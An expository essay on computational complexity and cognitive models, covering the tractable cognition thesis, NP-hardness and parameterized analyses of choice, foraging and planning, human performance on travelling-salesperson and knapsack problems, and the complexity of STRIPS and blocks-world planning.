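# Computational tractability and cognitive models: why general models of thinking are hard to compute, and whether machine learning changes that

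## What makes a cognitive model tractable or intractable?

Computational complexity theory, a branch of computer science, classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. Many theories of the mind describe a mental ability as a computation. Planning, for instance, takes in goals and beliefs and produces a plan, so complexity theory can be used to calculate how fast the required time and memory grow as the number of goals and beliefs increases. A model is tractable if it can be computed with realistic time and memory even when its inputs are large, and intractable otherwise. Iris van Rooij, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University, has done much to develop this kind of analysis. *The Tractable Cognition Thesis* (van Rooij, 2008) sets out its guiding assumption, that human cognitive capacities must be tractable.

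Van Rooij and Guest (2026), in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, claim that these analyses repeatedly show the same trade-off: existing models of abilities such as planning, categorisation and analogy are either tractable but narrow in the inputs they accept, or general but intractable. They also claim that machine learning gives no good reason to expect models that are both general and tractable. The question is whether the trade-off is a fact about thinking itself or only about the models written so far, and whether systems that learn from data change the answer.

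### Describing an ability as inputs and outputs

Asking how hard a computation is requires first separating what a mind computes from how it does so. The vision scientist David Marr drew that distinction in his book *Vision* (1982), which proposed three levels of explanation. The computational level specifies which output belongs to each input, the algorithmic level describes the step-by-step procedure for producing that output, and the implementational level describes the neurons or circuits that carry out the steps. Marr's example was a cash register, whose computational-level theory is addition, F(a, b) = a + b, as van Rooij, Blokpoel and colleagues retell it in the textbook *Cognition and Intractability* (2019). That theory stays the same whether the procedure uses decimal or binary numbers, and whether a cash register, a pocket calculator or a brain does the adding.

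Marr also wanted the computational level to cover why a system computes what it does. *Marr's computational level and delineating phenomena* notes that he never gave a systematic account of this level, and that philosophers have since interpreted it in radically different ways. These disagreements mostly don't affect complexity analysis, which only requires specifying what the system computes.

The textbook's running example is choosing toppings for a pizza. On one familiar account of decision-making, people pick whichever combination has the greatest utility, meaning subjective value. As a computational-level model, that comes to two lines:

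*Generalized Subset Choice*
Input: a set of n items, and a value for every combination of them.
Output: a combination with the highest value.

The same two lines describe drawing up a guest list, filling a shopping basket, selecting a committee or prescribing several medicines together. Each of these is a capacity, which *Theory Before the Test* (van Rooij and Baggio, 2021) defines as a more or less reliable ability to turn some initial state into a resulting one. A laboratory task is a much narrower situation that an experimenter sets up to observe a capacity. If the task is to choose from three toppings, a model can fit volunteers' choices perfectly by comparing eight combinations, but that doesn't show how anyone chooses from thirty.

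It is easy to mistake the effects a task produces, such as a characteristic pattern of response times, for the capacity that needs explaining. Van Rooij and Baggio illustrate the difference with an example from the philosopher Robert Cummins. One machine multiplies digit by digit, roughly as children learn to do at school, and another multiplies by repeated addition. The adding machine takes twice as long to compute 24 × N as 12 × N, while the digit-by-digit machine does not. This difference in timing helps an experimenter tell which algorithm a machine is using. But both machines have the same capacity to multiply, and a theory that covered only the timing would not explain that capacity.

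### Why growth matters more than speed

The obvious way to compute Generalized Subset Choice is to check every combination and keep the best. Each item is either in or out, so n items give 2^n combinations. Here n is the input size, which measures how big a problem is. (A written list of all the values would itself have 2^n entries, so we have to assume that the chooser judges the value of each combination as it comes up.) The running times below are for a machine that performs a billion steps a second.

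| Input size n | n² steps | 2^n steps |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.4 microseconds | 1 millisecond |
| 40 | 1.6 microseconds | 18 minutes |
| 60 | 3.6 microseconds | 36.5 years |
| 100 | 10 microseconds | 4 × 10^13 years |

A billion steps a second is a generous estimate for a brain. The textbook uses 100 combinations a second, so thirty toppings take four months and forty take three and a half centuries. But the choice of speed has little effect on how many items can be handled. A machine a thousand times faster, or a thousand machines working in parallel, can handle only about ten more items in the same time, because 2^10 is roughly a thousand.

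Theorists therefore classify problems by how fast the number of steps needed to solve them grows with the input size, n. A problem counts as tractable if it can be solved in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than n^c for some fixed exponent c. Exponential growth, such as 2^n, eventually overtakes every polynomial. This convention is fairly coarse, since an algorithm that takes n^50 steps is polynomial yet far too slow to use, but it works tolerably well because most polynomial algorithms found for natural problems have small exponents.

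In Generalized Subset Choice, a chooser must inspect every combination to be sure of finding the best one, because the value of one combination can't be inferred from the value of another. Van Rooij and colleagues also describe a tractable model, Additive Subset Choice, in which the value of a pizza is the sum of the values of its toppings. The chooser can go through the list once and take every topping with a positive value, so the number of steps grows only in proportion to n. However, this model ignores how toppings interact, so it would put pineapple and olives on the same pizza for a person who likes each but hates them together.

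A compromise, which the textbook calls Binary Subset Choice, gives each topping a value and each pair of toppings an additional positive or negative value for how well they go together. This leaves out three-way interactions, which people may well have, but it covers cases like the olives, where the value of one topping depends on another. Thirty toppings require only 30 single values and 435 pair values, and the values of different combinations are no longer independent. An efficient algorithm might therefore exist, and showing that one probably doesn't takes a different kind of argument.

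### P, NP and proof by translation

Complexity theorists prefer yes-or-no questions, so instead of asking for the best pizza, they ask whether any pizza has a value of at least t. *Parameterized Complexity Results for a Model of Theory of Mind* (2016), an analysis of how people reason about one another's beliefs, points out that a lower bound on the difficulty of the yes-or-no question is also a lower bound on the difficulty of the search. This is because anyone who can find the best pizza can immediately check whether its value is at least t.

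The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. The chapter *Classical Complexity Classes* (van Rooij, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2019) defines NP as the class of yes-or-no problems for which a "yes" can be verified in polynomial time. The topping question is in NP because we can check whether a given pizza reaches t by adding up its values. Every problem in P is also in NP. Whether NP contains any other problems is an open question, but nearly all computer scientists believe that it does (P ≠ NP).

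A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for all of them. The usual proof is a reduction, an efficient translation of a problem already known to be NP-hard into the new one. For choosing toppings, the known problem can be Independent Set, which computer scientists proved NP-hard long ago. In this problem, a host wants to invite the largest possible group of guests among whom no two have quarrelled. Each guest becomes a topping worth 1. Each pair who have quarrelled gets a joint value of −2, and every other pair gets 0. Removing one topping from a quarrelling pair always improves the pizza, because it loses 1 and gains at least 2. The best pizza therefore contains no quarrelling pair, and its value equals the number of guests its toppings represent.

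Writing out the translation takes hardly any time, so a fast algorithm for Binary Subset Choice would also solve the host's problem fast, and through it every problem in NP. The translation has to go from guests to toppings. Translating toppings into guests wouldn't prove that choosing toppings is hard, because an easy problem can also be translated into a hard one.

An NP-hardness result concerns the worst case. If P ≠ NP, which nobody has proved, the result rules out an algorithm that is both correct and fast on every input. Many inputs may still be easy, possibly including the ones people encounter. P ≠ NP implies only that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for these problems. That they take exponential time is a stronger conjecture, although writers in this field often treat the two claims as the same.

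### Where the hardness comes from

Parameterized complexity theory, which Rod Downey and Michael Fellows founded in the 1990s, is a set of tools for finding out what makes some inputs hard when others may be easy. A parameter is some feature of the input, such as the number of toppings that interact. Van Rooij, Evans and colleagues give the standard definition in *Identifying Sources of Intractability in Cognitive Models* (2008). A problem is fixed-parameter tractable for a parameter k if some algorithm solves every input within f(k) × n^c steps, where n is the size of the input, c is a constant, and f is any computable function of k alone. The number of steps may grow very quickly with k, but for any fixed k it grows at most polynomially with n.

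Suppose a person has opinions about 1,000 items, only ten of which ever clash with or improve one another. To find the best selection, she can try all 2^10 combinations of those ten and add each of the other 990 that has a positive value. With n items, k of which interact, this takes 2^k × n steps if we generously allow n steps per combination. Here that is 1,024 × 1,000, or about a million steps, which a machine running a billion steps a second finishes in a millisecond. Exhaustive search over all 1,000 items would take 2^1000 steps, a number with 302 digits. This method is fast only while k is small. With sixty interacting items, the same machine would need more than 36,000 years.

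It is not obvious in advance which features will make a model tractable. Limiting the choice to ten toppings is not enough, because there are about 2.6 × 10^23 ways to choose ten items from a thousand, and going through them would take eight million years. Theorists do not expect a way around this in general, because Independent Set with a limit on the number of guests is W[1]-hard, the parameterized counterpart of NP-hard. Their expectation rests on a separate unproven assumption, similar in spirit to P ≠ NP. Limiting the clashes is not enough either, because Independent Set stays NP-hard even if no guest has quarrelled with more than three others.

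Van Rooij, Evans and colleagues call a set of parameters a source of complexity if the problem is fixed-parameter tractable for the whole set but not for any smaller part of it. A problem can have several such sources, and keeping the parameters in any one of them small is enough to make the problem tractable.

A problem can be "fixed-parameter tractable" and still be impractical to solve. The definition allows f(k) to be 2^(2^k), which makes an algorithm impractical even at k = 10. *Exploring Viable Algorithmic Options for Learning from Demonstration (LfD)* (2022) therefore adds the condition that f be well-behaved enough for f(k) to remain a small constant at the parameter values in question. *A Note On Tractability and AI* (2013) argues more loosely that equating the label with "efficiently solvable" takes some judgement about the problem at hand, though most known algorithms do have reasonable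 growth.

### An analysis from start to finish

Van Rooij and Baggio work through an invented case in which an animal has to decide in what order to visit its feeding sites. They first formalise the problem. The input is a home base and n sites, with the amount of food at each site and the effort of travelling between every two places. The output is a round trip that visits every site and yields at least enough food to make up for the effort of travel. The animal could instead collect as much food as it can for a fixed amount of travel, or make the surplus as large as possible, but each of these would be a different model and need its own analysis.

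The next step is to classify the problem. Finding a round trip that uses no more energy than the food provides amounts to the travelling-salesperson problem, which asks for a round trip within a given limit and is NP-hard. Timing a program could not have established this because, as van Rooij and colleagues observe, a slow run shows only that one algorithm is slow, and another might be fast on the same inputs. A hardness proof covers every algorithm for the problem, so it also applies to an animal that never plans and forms its route by picking one site after another.

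The theorist then looks for the features that make the problem hard and restricts them. *Computational foundations of the human world* (2026) summarizes van Rooij as saying that people find and work within tractable parts of a problem instead of solving all of it, and a restriction is a guess about which part. Van Rooij and Baggio offer two possible restrictions for the foraging animal. The number of sites could be small, say five at most, which leaves no more than 120 orders to check. Or each site could have enough food to replace the energy used on the most demanding trip between any two places, plus 1/n of that energy, where n is the number of sites.

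Under the second restriction, the n sites are rich enough that the animal collects at least n + 1 times the cost of the most costly leg. A round trip has n + 1 legs, so the animal collects at least as much as the trip costs, whatever order it visits the sites in. The model is tractable because the animal has nothing left to work out. The result is legitimate, but it shows that one can make a model tractable by removing the difficulty that made the ability interesting.

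The theorist must then test whether the restriction is true. In the lecture *Why cognitive scientists should care about computational complexity*, Van Rooij (2018) treats this as a separate step, which involves checking that the restricted features are small in everyday situations and testing in the laboratory whether performance breaks down when they are large. In the foraging model, for example, an animal with the five-site restriction should do badly with twelve sites, and one that depends on rich sites should do badly when food is sparse. If the animal copes well, the restricted model is wrong about that animal. The unrestricted model is still intractable, so the theorist has to find a different restriction or a different model.

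## Must a theory of human cognition be tractable?

Rejecting the unrestricted foraging model because it is intractable makes sense only if animals cannot compute intractable functions. For people, this assumption is the tractable cognition thesis, on which an intractable model cannot be right as it stands. The argument for it has four premises:

1. A cognitive capacity turns inputs into outputs, and people who have the capacity really do produce those outputs.
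2. Brains are finite. They have a limited number of cells, and each cell works at a limited speed.
3. People usually respond within seconds or minutes, even when a situation has many elements.
4. For inputs of the size people deal with, an intractable function takes more steps than a brain can carry out in that time.

Few people dispute the first three. Most objections target the fourth, which links a physical fact about brains to a mathematical classification defined without reference to seconds or neurons.

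If the argument works, it counts against models and casts no doubt on what people can do. In *Logic and Complexity in Cognitive Science*, Isaac, Szymanik and Verbrugge (2014) say that when people seem to manage a task that has no efficient solution, this is evidence that those people are solving a different, simpler problem. The constraint can also only rule models out, since a tractable model can still be false.

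The philosopher Christopher Cherniak made an early version of the argument in *Minimal Rationality* (1986). A perfectly rational person would keep all her beliefs consistent. The obvious way to check their consistency is to use a truth table, which has a row for every combination of true and false. Cherniak imagined a computer that checks each row in the time light takes to cross a proton. After twenty billion years, it would not have finished the table for 138 independent beliefs.

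Others soon applied the same reasoning to particular abilities. Hector Levesque (1988) pointed out that general logical reasoning is intractable, and proposed that realistic models use restricted languages, such as one that allows only if-then rules with a single conclusion. John Tsotsos (1990) showed that visual search is NP-complete (NP-hard and itself in NP) if the viewer's knowledge of the target doesn't guide it. Isaac and colleagues conclude that a model of visual search is plausible only if such knowledge narrows the search. They credit Marcello Frixione (2001) with the first explicit published statement of the general thesis that cognitive capacities can be computed in polynomial time.

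The thesis would rule out a lot of existing work. In her 2018 lecture, van Rooij listed purportedly intractable models of belief revision, decision-making, grammar learning, similarity and vision, among others. But the thesis can also lead to better models. In a well-known puzzle, a father tells his children that at least one of them has a muddy forehead, and then asks repeatedly whether anyone knows if their own is muddy. Each child sees every forehead but their own. The standard logical model includes every combination of muddy and clean foreheads, so it has 2^n states for n children. Nina Gierasimczuk and Jakub Szymanik realised that only the number of muddy children matters, and their model needs 2n + 1 states, according to Isaac and colleagues. For twenty children, that is 41 states instead of 1,048,576.

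### Polynomial time or a small parameter?

The thesis needs a definition of "tractable", and van Rooij compared two in her doctoral dissertation, *Tractable Cognition* (2003). The P-Cognition thesis, which she described as the dominant view, limits cognitive capacities to functions computable in polynomial time. The FPT-Cognition thesis, her own proposal, limits them to functions that are fixed-parameter tractable for some parameters that are small in practice.

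She preferred the second because the first rejects too many models. Some problems are NP-hard only because of a feature that is nearly always small in the situations people face, and a model of those situations shouldn't be rejected because of inputs that never come up. She also thought that looking for such features would lead psychologists to interesting facts about cognition.

Szymanik and Verbrugge (2018), in *Tractability and the computational mind*, give two examples of fixed-parameter tractable problems. The first is checking whether a logical formula can be true. This takes about n × 2^k steps, where n is the formula's length and k is the number of distinct statements in it, so even a long formula is easy to check if it repeats the same few statements. The second is the travelling-salesperson problem. If all the cities lie on a circle, the shortest tour goes round it. When some cities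 lie inside the circle, the number of those cities is the parameter that makes the problem fixed-parameter tractable.

Language is a harder test for the P-Cognition thesis. In "She beat her although she played black", a listener must work out which woman each pronoun refers to. Eric Ristad (1993) argued that this problem is NP-complete in general, and that any good theory of it must therefore be NP-complete too. The usual reasoning would reject an intractable model as wrong, but Ristad kept it. Szymanik and Verbrugge suggest that the hardness may come from a feature that is usually very small in real conversation. That would reconcile Ristad's result with the FPT-Cognition thesis, but they knew of nobody who had done the analysis.

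Every function computable in polynomial time is also fixed-parameter tractable, so the FPT-Cognition thesis is weaker than the claim that cognitive functions are computable in polynomial time. Without the condition that the parameters be small, the thesis would allow any computable function, because a theorist could choose the input size itself as the parameter. Only observation can establish whether the parameters are in fact small.

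Szymanik and Verbrugge describe a case where this is uncertain. In stories used to test children's understanding of other people's beliefs, one character might move a chocolate bar while another isn't looking. Iris van de Pol and colleagues showed that keeping track of what the characters believe is intractable in general. It becomes fixed-parameter tractable if the number of updates to the characters' beliefs and the number of events in each update stay small. Both are small in the standard laboratory stories, but they may not be in everyday life.

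### Does the brain's hardware escape the limit?

If no serial algorithm can solve a problem in polynomial time, no parallel algorithm can either, provided the number of processors grows only polynomially with the input. A serial machine can imitate p processors by doing the work of each in turn, which takes roughly p times as long. If p grows polynomially and the parallel machine takes polynomial time, the serial machine also takes polynomial time, because the product of two polynomials is a polynomial. This addresses the common objection that complexity theory counts steps taken one after another, while the brain does a vast number of things at once.

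Suppose an exhaustive search over combinations of n items uses n³ processors, each checking a billion combinations a second. With 100 items, the search would take a million processors 40 million years. With 200 items, it would take eight million processors about 6 × 10^36 years. The number of processors would have to grow exponentially to stop the search time from doing so, and no brain can grow like that.

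However, parallelism does affect how large an input has to be before the limit matters. Suppose, generously, that a brain has 10^15 synapses and that each checks a thousand combinations a second. Together they could check all the combinations of sixty items in about a second, but a hundred items would take about 40,000 years. This calculation ignores wiring, memory and everything else the brain has to do, but it shows that the argument against exhaustive search depends on some inputs being large.

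Another objection is that the brain may not be a Turing machine, the simple abstract computer that complexity theory uses in its definitions. The usual reply is the Invariance Thesis. In Isaac and colleagues' version, any two physically realistic machines given reasonably encoded inputs differ by at most a polynomial in the number of steps they need. Nobody can prove this, because "physically realistic" isn't a mathematical term, but Isaac and colleagues argue that it holds for every machine anyone knows how to build.

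Some theoretical machines break the rule. For example, an analogue neural network that stores numbers with unlimited precision is more powerful than any Turing machine. Isaac and colleagues reply that thermal noise limits the precision of every physical system, including the brain. Hava Siegelmann, who studied these networks, argued that a finite number of digits is enough, but the number required grows with the length of the computation.

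Quantum computers are a more serious exception than this reply implies. They can factor large numbers in polynomial time, which no known algorithm for ordinary computers can do. But few computer scientists expect them to solve NP-hard problems in polynomial time, and there is little evidence that thinking depends on quantum computation.

*We should only expect to find the Computational Mind beyond the scope of the Church Turing Thesis* makes a milder version of the objection. It accepts that Turing machines can compute everything that any mechanism can, but argues that they are not sufficient for exploring the range of ways sophisticated machines compute. This is a fair point about how to describe a mind that takes in new information while it works. But each of that mind's responses still takes a certain number of steps, so a theorist can ask how that number grows.

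### Small inputs and rare worst cases

Complexity classes describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, but the inputs people face are often small. Szymanik and Verbrugge give the example of a logic student checking a formula of length 18. They reply that unlimited input size is an idealisation, like the point masses of Newtonian physics. They add that people can form beliefs and plans in an endless variety of situations, so any fixed limit on input size would be arbitrary. They also point out that in linguistics, the assumption that sentences can be of any length led to generative grammar.

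This explains why the idealisation is useful, but it doesn't prove that people never compute an intractable function on small inputs. Someone might propose that a person never weighs more than ten considerations at once when making a plan. That theory would be legitimate and testable, with input size as the small parameter, but it would be a restricted theory of planning, so its defender couldn't also claim to have a general one.

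A finite mind couldn't memorise the right answers either, even for modest inputs. With thirty guests there are 435 pairs, and each pair either has or hasn't quarrelled. A table of the best guest lists would therefore need 2^435 entries, or about 10^131, which is far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

A more serious objection is that worst cases may be rare, in which case an intractable model might need little revision. Modern programs for checking logical formulas handle many practical problems with tens of thousands of variables, even though the general problem is NP-complete. Isaac and colleagues recommend supplementing worst-case analysis with average-case analysis, which measures how difficult a problem is on typical inputs.

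The claim that typical cases are easy is useful only if the theorist specifies which cases are easy and why people mostly encounter those. Randomly generated inputs may be nothing like the inputs people encounter. The theorist also has to specify what people do with the hard inputs. If people answer correctly but take extremely long, experimenters can look for the delay. If they give a different answer, they are computing a different function from the one in the model.

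Just as some polynomial algorithms are too slow to use, some non-polynomial ones are fast enough. Isaac and colleagues mention a running time of n^((1/5) log log n), which is not polynomial but stays below n² until n has more than 9,500 digits.

Complexity classes also don't reliably match what people find difficult. Isaac and colleagues describe the P-Cognition thesis as the claim that tractable tasks are easy and intractable ones hard, but Szymanik and Verbrugge report evidence against such a simple match. Working out the best moves in a turn-based game takes polynomial time in the size of the game tree, the diagram of every possible sequence of moves, but adults often do badly at such games without some training. Keeping track of beliefs in stories is PSPACE-complete in general, which theorists believe is harder than NP-complete, yet most children can do it for one person's belief at about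 four. They manage beliefs about beliefs between five and seven, although the extra layer adds little formal complexity. Szymanik and Verbrugge suspect that the limits of working memory explain the delay.

These findings don't refute the constraint, because the children's stories are short and a problem that is intractable in general can be easy on short inputs. But the findings mean that a complexity class is at best an outer limit on what people can compute, and a poor measure of how difficult a particular task will feel.

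### What people do with hard problems

Some experiments test whether formal complexity predicts effort on tasks that are well within polynomial time. Szymanik and Marcin Zajenkowski asked people to judge whether sentences with different quantifiers, words such as "some" and "most", were true. A very simple machine can check "every car is red" by looking at the cars one at a time and stopping if it finds one that isn't red. "More than seven cars are red" requires a machine with more internal states, and "more than half of the cars are red" requires a separate memory for comparing two counts. Isaac and colleagues report that people were fastest with "some" and "every". They took longer with "more than k" as k increased, and longest with "more than half" and "less than half". In a brain-imaging study by Corey McMillan and colleagues, only sentences about proportions activated the prefrontal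 cortex, which is involved in working memory.

All these sentences are easy to check by the standards of complexity theory, so the results provide no evidence about the border between tractable and intractable problems. Checking a sentence with "each other", however, can be intractable. On one reading, "most members of parliament refer to each other" means that more than half of them form a group in which every two members refer to each other. Looking for such a group is a version of the host's problem of finding guests with no quarrels among them. Szymanik conjectured that listeners tend to choose readings that are easier to compute. According to Szymanik and Verbrugge, an experiment by Fabian Schlotterbeck and Oliver Bott (2013) showed that the border does predict how difficult people find such sentences.

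Other experiments give people NP-hard problems directly. In 1996, James MacGregor and Thomas Ormerod asked volunteers to draw the shortest tour through 10 or 20 points. The volunteers' tours were close in length to the shortest known tours, much shorter than those produced by three standard computer shortcuts, and on average shorter than 99.9% of random tours.

Dry, Lee and colleagues (2006), in *Human Performance on Visually Presented Traveling Salesperson Problems*, tested how this ability scales. Forty people each solved twelve problems, ranging from 10 to 120 points in steps of 10. Total time grew almost linearly, by about 1.7 seconds per point, so 120 points took around three and a half minutes. Five other people traced finished tours so that the researchers could subtract drawing time, and the remaining thinking time was also close to linear. Tours became longer relative to the estimated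 optimum as problems grew, levelling off at about 11% over it for problems with more than 70 points.

There are about 3 × 10^196 tours of 120 points, so nobody compared more than a tiny fraction of them. Dry and colleagues also found that linear growth fitted the total times over a billion times better than growth with n², which counts against several standard algorithms as models of what people do. But the tours people produced this quickly were 11% too long, so people weren't computing the shortest tour, which is the NP-hard problem the instructions set.

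The skill may also be narrow. Chronicle, MacGregor and Ormerod (2006), in *Optimizing and “Pessimizing”*, asked people to find the longest tour instead. People did much worse at this than at finding short tours, and worse than a simple algorithm that always moves to the furthest remaining point. A general talent for optimisation should show in both tasks. Short tours may be easy partly because people can see them in the arrangement of the points. Ormerod and Chronicle (1999), in *Global perceptual processing in problem solving*, found a linear relationship between how well-formed a tour looked to people as a figure and how close it was to the optimum.

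Vision helps people less with the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items whose total weight stays within a limit. This problem is NP-hard. Murawski and Bossaerts (2016), in *How Humans Solve Complex Problems*, gave twenty people eight such problems, with two attempts at each and up to four minutes per attempt. Each problem had 10 to 12 items, according to the review *Uncertainty and computational complexity*.

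People found the best set in only 37.4% of attempts, but the sets they submitted had on average 97.4% of the maximum value. That average is much less impressive than it sounds, because filling the knapsack at random would already give 85.3%. People gained about four fifths of the remaining value. The average submitted value was also higher on problems where fewer people found the best set. A value close to the maximum is therefore poor evidence that someone has solved, or nearly solved, the problem.

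Murawski and Bossaerts also found that people succeeded less often as the number of items rose. People also did worse when a problem required more trial and error before the obvious shortcut, taking the items with the most value for their weight, would lead to the best set. Franco and colleagues (2021) likewise found that general properties of a problem predict people's effort and performance.

Later studies avoid the ambiguity of near-misses by asking a yes-or-no question, so each answer is either right or wrong. In *The neural dynamics associated with computational complexity* (2024), twenty volunteers had their brains scanned while they decided whether any set of items within the weight limit could reach a given value. According to *Computational complexity drives sustained deliberation* (2023), recent work with people shows that computational complexity affects their effort, response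 times and performance.

Near-optimal performance on small problems can't show that people compute the optimum or that their method would work on larger ones. Twelve items have only 4,096 combinations, which a person could check in 41 seconds at the textbook's rate of 100 a second, so an exponential method and a polynomial one would both fit within the four minutes. People tried about 14 different sets per attempt, which is much better evidence against exhaustive search than their high scores are. For the same reason, the tour experiments are most informative where they measure how time and error change as the number of points grows from 10 to 120.

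A model in which people find a good answer rather than the best one isn't automatically tractable either, because for many NP-hard problems even getting close to the best answer is NP-hard.

These experiments could hardly refute the tractable cognition thesis, because when people succeed, a defender can always say they must have been solving an easier problem. That response is reasonable only if the defender specifies the easier problem, so that someone can test the claim. It would seriously threaten the thesis if people reliably found exact answers, within minutes, to NP-hard problems with hundreds of elements and no helpful structure in the inputs, but none of these experiments comes close to showing that.

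## Why is general planning intractable?

The travelling-salesperson and knapsack problems are each about one kind of situation. Planning is a much broader capacity, since people plan meals, journeys, careers and burglaries, so a general model of it can't mention food or roads. The best-known way to write such a model is the STRIPS format, which Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson introduced in 1971 with a planning program of the same name. As a computational-level model, it looks like this:

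*STRIPS Planning*
Input: a set of conditions, each true or false; a start state, which fixes the truth of every condition; a goal, which lists conditions that must end up true or false; and a set of actions, each with preconditions and effects.
Output: a sequence of actions that leads from the start state to one that satisfies the goal.

An action's preconditions are what must be true before anyone can perform it, and its effects are what it makes true or false. For example, frying an egg requires a raw egg and a clean pan. Afterwards there is a fried egg, the pan is dirty, and the raw egg is gone.

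Most theoretical work uses a simpler setting called the blocks world, which researchers still use to test planning programs, including language models. Some blocks stand on a table, singly or in stacks, and the planner can move one block at a time from the top of a stack. In *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, Bylander (1994) writes out the action of moving block A from the table to block B. The action has three preconditions: A is on the table, A is clear (nothing is on top of it), and B is clear. Its three effects are that A is on B, A is no longer on the table, and B is no longer clear.

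### Short descriptions, many arrangements

Three blocks can be arranged in stacks in 13 ways, five in 501 and ten in 58,941,091. These figures come from *Number of "sets of lists"*, an entry in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) that gives the number of ways to divide n things into ordered lists. Each stack is an ordered list of blocks.

The description of the problem grows far more slowly than the number of possible arrangements. Bylander counts b² + b conditions and b³ − b² actions for b blocks, which comes to 420 conditions and 7,600 actions for twenty blocks. But twenty blocks have about 3.3 × 10^20 arrangements, and a computer checking a billion a second would need more than 10,000 years to check them all.

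This explains why blind search fails, but it doesn't prove that planning is hard. Twenty numbers can be arranged in 2.4 × 10^18 orders, yet a computer sorts them almost instantly because it doesn't try every order. There might be a similar way to find a plan without trying every possible one.

### Bylander's results

Bylander showed that an efficient algorithm for all of STRIPS planning almost certainly doesn't exist. He proved that deciding whether a problem has any plan, however long, is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, no matter how much time it takes, and the PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in it. The class contains all of NP, and most theorists believe it is larger.

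A planner can use little memory by repeatedly halving the problem. With n conditions there are at most 2^n states, so a plan that never returns to the same state has fewer than 2^n steps. To check whether a plan of a certain length leads from one state to another, the planner tries every state as the halfway point and checks each half the same way. After about n halvings only single steps are left, so it never stores more than about n states at once. The search can still take a long time, because the planner goes through all the possible halfway states again at every level.

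Bylander proved that the problem is as hard as anything in PSPACE by translating computations into planning problems. The conditions in these problems record facts about a Turing machine, such as which symbol is at which position on its tape, and three actions together carry out one step of the machine. The goal is for the machine to accept its input, so a plan exists exactly when it does. A fast planner could therefore quickly predict the outcome of any computation that uses a polynomial amount of memory. Bylander points out that the result applies equally to planners that deliberate, react to events or adapt old plans.

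Each action in this translation has at most two preconditions and two effects, so planning is hard even when the actions are simple. The table gives Bylander's results for different limits on the actions. A positive precondition requires something to be true, and a positive effect makes something true. The numbers are maximums.

| Limits on every action | Is there any plan? | Is there a plan of at most k actions? |
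|---|---|---|
| None | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Two positive preconditions, two effects | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Any preconditions, one effect | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| One precondition, any effects | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Any preconditions, only positive effects | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| One precondition, one positive effect | NP-complete | NP-complete |
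| Only positive preconditions, one effect | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| One precondition, any effects, and a fixed maximum number of goals | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| No preconditions, any effects | Polynomial | NP-complete |

If actions can only make conditions true, the planner never loses anything it has achieved. A plan then needs no more steps than there are conditions, which brings the problem down to NP. It remains NP-complete because one action can still rule out another. Suppose a town has many pairs of rival clubs, and no club admits members of its rival. A newcomer has a list of goals, each of which she can achieve through any of up to three clubs. Joining a club has one precondition (not belonging to its rival) and one positive effect (membership). Finding out whether some set of memberships achieves all her goals is the standard NP-complete problem of finding out whether a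 logical formula can be made true, and this is essentially how Bylander proved the result.

The problem can be solved in polynomial time if preconditions only require facts to be true and each action has a single effect. An extra true fact then never blocks an action, so the planner can make facts true first and make the necessary ones false at the end.

This tractability can be lost when planners use general rules to work out the indirect effects of their actions. Bylander showed that with if-then rules that each have a single conclusion, planning is PSPACE-complete even if actions have no preconditions and only one positive effect. Levesque had proposed languages of this kind to make logical reasoning tractable, so a restriction that makes one cognitive capacity tractable may not do the same for another.

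Bylander left open the cases where actions have one effect and some fixed number of preconditions, but he guessed that they would be easier than PSPACE-complete. According to *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026), a 2014 proof showed that he was wrong, because two preconditions are enough to make the problem PSPACE-complete. With one precondition and one effect, the problem is NP-hard, but nobody knows whether it is in NP. It would be in NP if the shortest plans always stayed reasonably short. Edelkamp and colleagues used a program for solving logical formulas and found that the shortest plan can need up to 29 actions with five conditions and 39 with six. The computation for six conditions took about two weeks, so small cases are unlikely to settle the question.

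### Why stacking blocks is easier

The blocks world breaks most of the limits in the table, since moving a block can have three preconditions and three effects. Finding a plan in it is still easy, but Gupta and Nau (1992) showed in *On the complexity of blocks-world planning* that finding a *shortest* plan is NP-hard.

An easy method is to put every misplaced block on the table and then build the required stacks from the bottom up. A block is misplaced if it, or any block below it, has to move. If twelve blocks are misplaced, each must move at least once, so the shortest plan has at least twelve moves. The easy method moves each block at most twice, so it takes at most 24 moves. Its plan is therefore never more than twice as long as the shortest one.

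Finding the shortest plan is hard because of what Gupta and Nau call deadlocks. Suppose A stands on C and B stands on D, and the goal is to have A on D and B on C. Neither A nor B can go straight to its final position, because the other is in the way, so one of them has to go on the table first. Here it doesn't matter which, but in larger problems a block can belong to several deadlocks, and the choice affects the length of the plan. In one of their examples, the shortest plan takes 15 moves, but every plan that puts block J on the table takes at least 16, even though moving J resolves three deadlocks and moving A, D or G resolves only two each. This is because A, D and G have to go to the table anyway, and moving them also resolves the deadlocks involving J.

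To prove NP-hardness, Gupta and Nau started from the problem of closing as few one-way streets as possible so that nobody can drive in a circle. They translated each circular route into a deadlock. If a blocks problem has no deadlocks, a simple method finds a shortest plan in polynomial time by moving blocks to their final positions whenever it can. This surprised researchers, who had mostly used the blocks world to study how achieving one goal can undo another. In the famous example, Sussman's anomaly, C stands on A, B stands alone, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. A planner that achieves either goal first has to undo it to achieve the other. But the problem contains no deadlock, and the simple method solves it in three moves.

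Programs do well in practice too. Slaney and Thiébaux, in *Linear time near-optimal planning in the blocks world*, report that their programs handle ten thousand blocks in a second, with plans that are on average well under twice the shortest length. Their program for finding the shortest plans copes "pretty well" with up to about 150 blocks, according to their *Blocks World*.

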